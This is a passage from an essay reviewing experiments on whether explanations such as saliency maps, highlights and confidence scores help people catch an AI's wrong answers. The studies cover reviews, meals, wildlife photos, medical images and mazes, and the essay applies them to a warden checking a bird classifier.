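In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Participants received advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Earlier studies had mostly used an AI that was much more accurate than its users, so anything that made people defer to it would have improved their scores.

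One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that had most influenced the recommendation. On the beer reviews, unaided people were 82 per cent accurate and the AI was 84 per cent accurate. People who saw its recommendation and confidence were 89 per cent accurate, and those who also saw highlights for the recommended answer were 88 per cent accurate. Overall, explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out.

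The book reviews were an exception. When the AI got one wrong, people who saw the highlights were 5 per cent more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so participants noticed them and became more wary. If so, people might be less wary of a model that makes human-like mistakes, because they would notice fewer of them.

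Some newer studies have similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised people's average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, but their accuracy was 48.8 per cent, compared with 49.8 per cent when they saw only the AI's prediction. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that visual explanations did not significantly improve people's ability to follow good advice and reject bad advice, but showing them the AI's confidence did.

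Explaining more than one side may reduce over-reliance. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested written explanations from language models and found that people accepted the smallest proportion of wrong answers when they saw reasons both for and against the answer. An image classifier could similarly show a map for its second choice, though a second bright patch would give people much less information than a written argument against the answer.

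### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified this ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave figures for the carbohydrates and flavour of possible replacements.

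Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. When the AI was wrong, the results were:

| Type of help | Found the right ingredient (%) | Followed the AI's wrong choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49 | – |
| Explanation shown immediately | 8 | 64 |
| Explanation after a step meant to prompt thought | 27 | 48 |

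The AI made errors when it failed to recognise the most important ingredient, so that ingredient was missing from its list. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed, but most people didn't. Every group that saw the AI's suggestion also saw an explanation, so the experiment shows that explanations failed to prevent overreliance, but not that they caused it.

The added steps also seem to have made people reject some good advice, since the two groups with AI help found the right ingredient about equally often (56 and 57 per cent) over all the photographs, including those the AI got right. Participants also tended to do worse on the AI's errors when they liked and trusted the system more. If the warden mainly wants to catch errors, naming the bird before looking at the classifier's answer would probably help, even if it's annoying.

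### When people and models find the same pictures hard

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied a task very close to the warden's. They asked 198 people whether pictures from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. In selective prediction, a model answers when it is likely to be right and otherwise passes the picture to a person. Each participant judged 80 pictures that the model had handed over, chosen so that the model's answer was right for half of them.

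Telling people only that the model had deferred a picture to them raised their accuracy from 58.4 to 61.9 per cent, perhaps because they concentrated harder. Showing them the model's answer made them less accurate overall. When they saw the answer but weren't told about the deferral, their accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points where the model was right but fell by 8.7 points where it was wrong.

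Bondi and colleagues attribute this imbalance to the fact that people and the model tended to find the same pictures difficult. Without seeing the model's answers, people were right about 66.3 per cent of the pictures it got right, but only 50.5 per cent of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. They already agreed with many of the model's right answers, so seeing those answers could change little. Its wrong answers came on pictures where people were unsure and easier to sway.

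This makes it even harder for people to supervise a model that makes the same mistakes they do. They may know which pictures the model is likely to get wrong, but be persuaded by its wrong answers instead of correcting them.

Showing the warden the classifier's answer could still help if the classifier were more accurate. If the gain of 5.1 points and the loss of 8.7 stayed the same, showing the answer would help overall once the model was right more than 63 per cent of the time (8.7 / (5.1 + 8.7)). But the effects would probably change on easier pictures, and Bondi and colleagues do not expect their specific results to hold for every dataset or use.

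### Maps on medical images

Much of the research on how image explanations affect people's decisions comes from medicine. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 94 radiographers and radiography students to look for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. They judged each image unaided and then with a Grad-CAM map, and later saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence.

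When there was an abnormality, accuracy fell from 65.9 to 57.6 per cent after people saw the map, then rose to 72.4 per cent after they saw the AI's diagnosis. The map apparently led some people to abandon a correct finding. This shows that a map can make people's judgements worse, though it isn't quite overreliance, since they hadn't yet seen the diagnosis.

The study is weak evidence about good models, because the AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Each participant also saw only three examinations, often on a phone, and always received the map before the diagnosis. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study with a more helpful AI. Thirty-five neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5 per cent accurate alone and 87.7 per cent accurate with the AI's prediction. Adding a SmoothGrad map raised their accuracy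 to 88.5 per cent, but this further increase could be due to chance.

In the worked example, the original classifier's map is useful because the warden treats a bright patch in the wrong place as a warning. A survey of hospital clinicians by Jabbour and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that people do this. The Hospitalist reports that the clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases, and that 226 saw AI predictions with explanations while 231 saw them without. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that predictions from deliberately biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and that explanations did not reduce the harm.

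Yet according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed the models relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. If people ignore odd-looking maps, training a model to produce human-looking ones would remove a warning that few people used.

Expertise only sometimes protects people from overreliance. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an AI marked supposed aneurysms on scans. When its marks were wrong, inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable 23.3 per cent of the time, compared with 63.3 per cent without the AI. Very experienced readers' ratings did not change. But *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on mammograms in which wrong suggestions cut even very experienced radiologists' accuracy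 from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

Explanations sometimes help. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance with an AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and worsened in two. The review also cites two studies in which explanations of incorrect advice made clinicians trust the AI less.

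### When a map makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason for these mixed results. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain from getting it right. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier.

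They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and in most of the studies it was right 80 per cent of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted a path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

Highlighting the path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares on a side, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") did not help, because following it took too much effort. When the software coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people tried this version. Raising the payment for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

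This is good evidence that overreliance isn't inevitable, but a path through a maze is an unusually good explanation because people can use it to check the answer. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer must be right, and the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. People can't check an answer this way with a heat map, since a bright area on a bird's neck doesn't prove that the bird is a heron.

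A human-like map is most like the maze path when the object is hard to find but easy to recognise. Suppose the classifier reports a heron in a wide view of a marsh, where the bird would be a grey speck near the horizon. Searching the picture might take a minute, but if the map is bright on the speck, the warden can zoom in and see whether it is a heron or a tree stump. A map that was bright on the water would help much less.

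In this case, even the retrained classifier's map could help. The location of its highlight doesn't show whether the answer is right, but the warden can look there and check. The map is little help when the classifier labels a picture empty, because the warden would still have to search the whole picture.

When the bird fills the picture, the warden can see it without a saliency map. If the difficulty is telling a heron from an egret, highlighting the head may help no more than the maps did with the foxes. A surgeon quoted in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* complained that saliency maps also leave out the model's confidence: "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions".

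With pictures like this, the map only seems to make checking easier, and it may discourage checking altogether. Suppose an undetected error gives the warden ten minutes of extra work later and a proper check takes a minute and a half. If 20 per cent of answers are wrong, a check saves two minutes of later work on average, so it is worth doing. If a map that highlights the bird persuades the warden that the risk is only 11 per cent, as it would have been with the original classifier, the expected saving appears to be 1.1 minutes and the warden will skip the check, even though the risk with the retrained classifier is still 20 per cent.
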